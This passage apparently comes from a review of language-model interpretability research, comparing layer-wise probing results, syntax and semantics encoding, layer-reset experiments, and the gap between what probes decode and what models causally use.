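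| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 6.52 / 7.03 | 6.11 / 6.19 | 6.70 / 7.38 |
| Entities | 6.55 / 7.30 | 6.02 / 6.08 | 6.36 / 6.87 |
| Semantic roles | 6.32 / 6.96 | 5.98 / 5.94 | 6.36 / 6.98 |
| Coreference | 6.53 / 7.91 | 6.14 / 6.54 | 6.82 / 8.27 |
| Relation classification | 6.62 / 7.63 | 6.42 / 7.18 | 6.65 / 7.70 |

The original version gives all five tasks a lower centre in XLNet than in BERT. It gives every task except entities a higher centre in ELECTRA than in BERT, though the difference is only about 0.03 layers for semantic roles and relation classification.

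All 15 original values lie between 5.9 and 6.9, near the middle of the network, because even the embeddings compress the labels a good deal. In BERT, the five tasks fall within 0.3 layers of each other. Semantic roles come first, and coreference is level with dependencies. This doesn't support the pipeline order, but the measure is a poor test of it because it gives all the tasks such similar values.

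Subtracting layer 0 spreads BERT's tasks over about one layer. Coreference and relation classification then come after the other three tasks in all three models, as they do by expected layer in BERT-large. But semantic roles come slightly before dependencies in every model, the reverse of the pipeline, and the position of entities varies. The datasets come from the same sources as in the original study, so their examples could still explain why coreference and relation classification come last.

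Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains the differences between models. BERT and XLNet have to recover words at the top of the network, which may displace linguistic information, while ELECTRA's task needs more context there. This could explain ELECTRA's strong upper layers, but not why XLNet's centres are lower than BERT's.

Fine-tuning the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another also reduced top-layer compression for entities, from 10.84 to 5.38 in XLNet but only from 15.64 to 13.60 in BERT.

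A change of method can also affect one task but not another. When Hewitt and colleagues gave the probe RoBERTa's embeddings along with a higher layer, part-of-speech information lasted into deeper layers, but the results for entities did not change. The relative depth of the two tasks can therefore depend on whether the probe receives the embeddings, as cumulative probes always do.

### Syntax and meaning in larger models

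*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compares whole sentences instead of training a probe for each task. It mainly studies DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and repeats the experiments on the smaller Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

They began with about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words. Each had a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same sequence of word classes but an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" are twins. Each sentence also had a paraphrase with a different structure, such as "The rules must be followed with care" for "We must carefully observe the rules".

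At each layer, the researchers checked whether sentences that were close together had twins that were also close together. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one set and looked up how near the matching pair was in the other set, where rank 1 is the nearest. They did this in both directions. If r is the average rank and N is the number of sentences, the similarity of the two sets is

Similarity = 1 − 2r / N

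The score is about 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and about 0 if the sets are unrelated. The same calculation with paraphrases measures semantic similarity.

In DeepSeek-V3, syntactic similarity was above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the vectors of each sentence's last six tokens. Semantic similarity was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and did not clearly fall until the last layer. Qwen2-7b behaved similarly. In Gemma3-12b, semantic similarity peaked much earlier and then dropped to its lowest point.

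These profiles partly support a syntax-first order, since syntactic similarity is high from the start and semantic similarity develops later. But syntax stays readable throughout, whereas in a sequence of separate stages it might give way to meaning.

The design has an advantage over the eight edge-probing tasks. Both comparisons start from the same short sentences, so a large difference in sentence length can't explain the result. But the syntactic test may be much easier for the early layers. Twins have the same word classes in the same order, and the embeddings alone are enough to identify most word classes, so a high score doesn't require parsing. Paraphrases use partly different words in a different order, so a low early score is likely. The researchers note that sentences with the same word classes can still differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the final phrase belongs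 with the verb, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", it belongs with "the twist". A test based on distinguishing such sentences might place syntax in later layers.

Acevedo and colleagues also tested whether syntactic and semantic information are separable. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same word classes to get a syntactic centroid, and the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic one. They then removed the component of each sentence's vector along a centroid. Removing the semantic component greatly reduced the similarity of paraphrases but largely preserved that of twins, whereas removing the syntactic component reduced both.

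This asymmetry would make sense if meaning builds on syntax. But it did not appear in a second test, which searched for each sentence's paraphrase among all the paraphrases. In DeepSeek-V3, removing the syntactic part raised the share of sentences whose paraphrase ranked in the top three from 85% to 90%.

Other measures place syntax at different depths. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* found that the geometry of the early layers separates function words, such as "the", from content words in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The paper compares this to the pipeline, but function words are also far more frequent, which could contribute to the split. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) looked for the individual units that respond most to syntax and found few in the middle layers, where most probing studies decode syntax best. This is compatible with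 the probing results, because a probe can combine weak signals from many units.

### Resetting layers before fine-tuning

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of whether the layers picked out by probes matter, in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*. They kept the original weights in the first k layers of BERT-base, replaced the weights in all the layers above with random ones, and fine-tuned the whole model on a new task. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether a paragraph answers a question, and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. If a layer's original weights are useful for a task, keeping them should improve the result.

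Probes on the first six layers scored near chance on all three tasks. But keeping those layers and resetting the rest led to large gains when there was plenty of fine-tuning data. With only 500 examples, the results followed the probe scores more closely. A layer can therefore prepare useful information for later layers even when a probe can't predict the answer from it, and how useful the layer appears depends on how much the model can learn during fine-tuning.

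On average, shuffling BERT's layers before fine-tuning reduced performance to little better than that of a randomly initialised network. The layers evidently depend on one another, as they would in a pipeline, but this is probably true of most deep networks. Resetting just one layer usually had little effect, which suggests that neighbouring layers are partly redundant.

These experiments measure how useful BERT's weights are for learning something new, not which information BERT uses when it predicts a hidden word. The tasks also differ from those in the expected-layer studies, so the results don't contradict the order of tasks found in those studies. But they show that a low probe score is a poor reason to consider a layer unimportant.

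### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If probes find the syntax that a model uses, we might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover grammatical trees, and in most models the best layer for this was in the first half of the network. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

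None of the three probes significantly predicted the overall BLiMP score. For the structural probe, a score 10 percentage points higher was associated with a BLiMP score only about 1.3 points higher (p = 0.117), and differences in probe score explained about 5% of the variation between models. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation. The researchers are cautious about that result because a control probe trained on word meanings significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, and there is no obvious reason why it should.

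Another check used individual sentences from four difficult sets. In three of them, for most models, the probe's success in finding the crucial grammatical link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time. If the probe and the model each succeeded half the time and their results were unrelated, they would match 50% of the time.

This is good evidence against using a probe score as a substitute for a grammar test, but weaker evidence that models don't use the syntax that probes find. The 32 models differ in size, design and training data, any of which could hide a relation, and the study did not test the effect of changing the vectors. It also compared the scores of the best layers, not their depths, so it doesn't show whether the depth of syntax matters, which *Derivational Probing* tried to test for agreement.

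### Readable at one layer, used at another

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides a simple case where information is readable but hardly used. The models process sequences of brackets, and probes can read from their vectors how deeply the brackets are nested, the distance between positions, and which open bracket has to close next. Removing the directions that encode depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the bracket that had to close next made performance collapse.

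*Encoded but Not Decoded* looks for a similar gap in language models, using sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one leaving in the first and John in the second, although Mary is the noun nearest to "leave" in both. The study tested seven models on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, and compared the models' answers with those of the best probe at any layer.

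The gap was largest for sentences of the "promised" type. When asked directly who was leaving, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose the right person in 25% of these sentences, while a probe was right in 90%. With a different question format, the larger Qwen3-14B Instruct was right 58% of the time, while the probe was right 100% of the time.

Part of the gap in the smaller models may come from the probe. A probe can learn that "promised" points to the first noun without finding any grammatical relation in the vectors. When the researchers tested the probes on verbs that were not in the probes' training data, only the probes on the 14-billion-parameter model remained accurate on these sentences.

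To find out where the models use the information, the researchers replaced the vectors at one layer with those from another sentence and checked whether this corrected wrong answers. In two models without instruction tuning, the replacement worked best at or close to the layer where the probe did best. In two instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow requests, it worked best ten layers after the probe's best layer, at layer 26 rather than 16 in the small model and layer 27 rather than 17 in the large one.

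The ten-layer difference is only approximate. In the small model, the best probe for the "promised" sentences alone was at layer 19, which reduces the difference to seven. In the large model, the best layer was 17 or 22, depending on which words' vectors the probe received. There were only 24 "promised" sentences, and the replacement corrected only some of the errors.

The large model is still the clearest example of why one number isn't enough to answer all three questions. A probe could identify who was leaving with more than 90% accuracy from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40, even for verbs that were not in its training data. Replacing the vectors had the largest effect at layer 27. A low expected layer for this information would be compatible with both results, since it would show only that most of the improvement came early.
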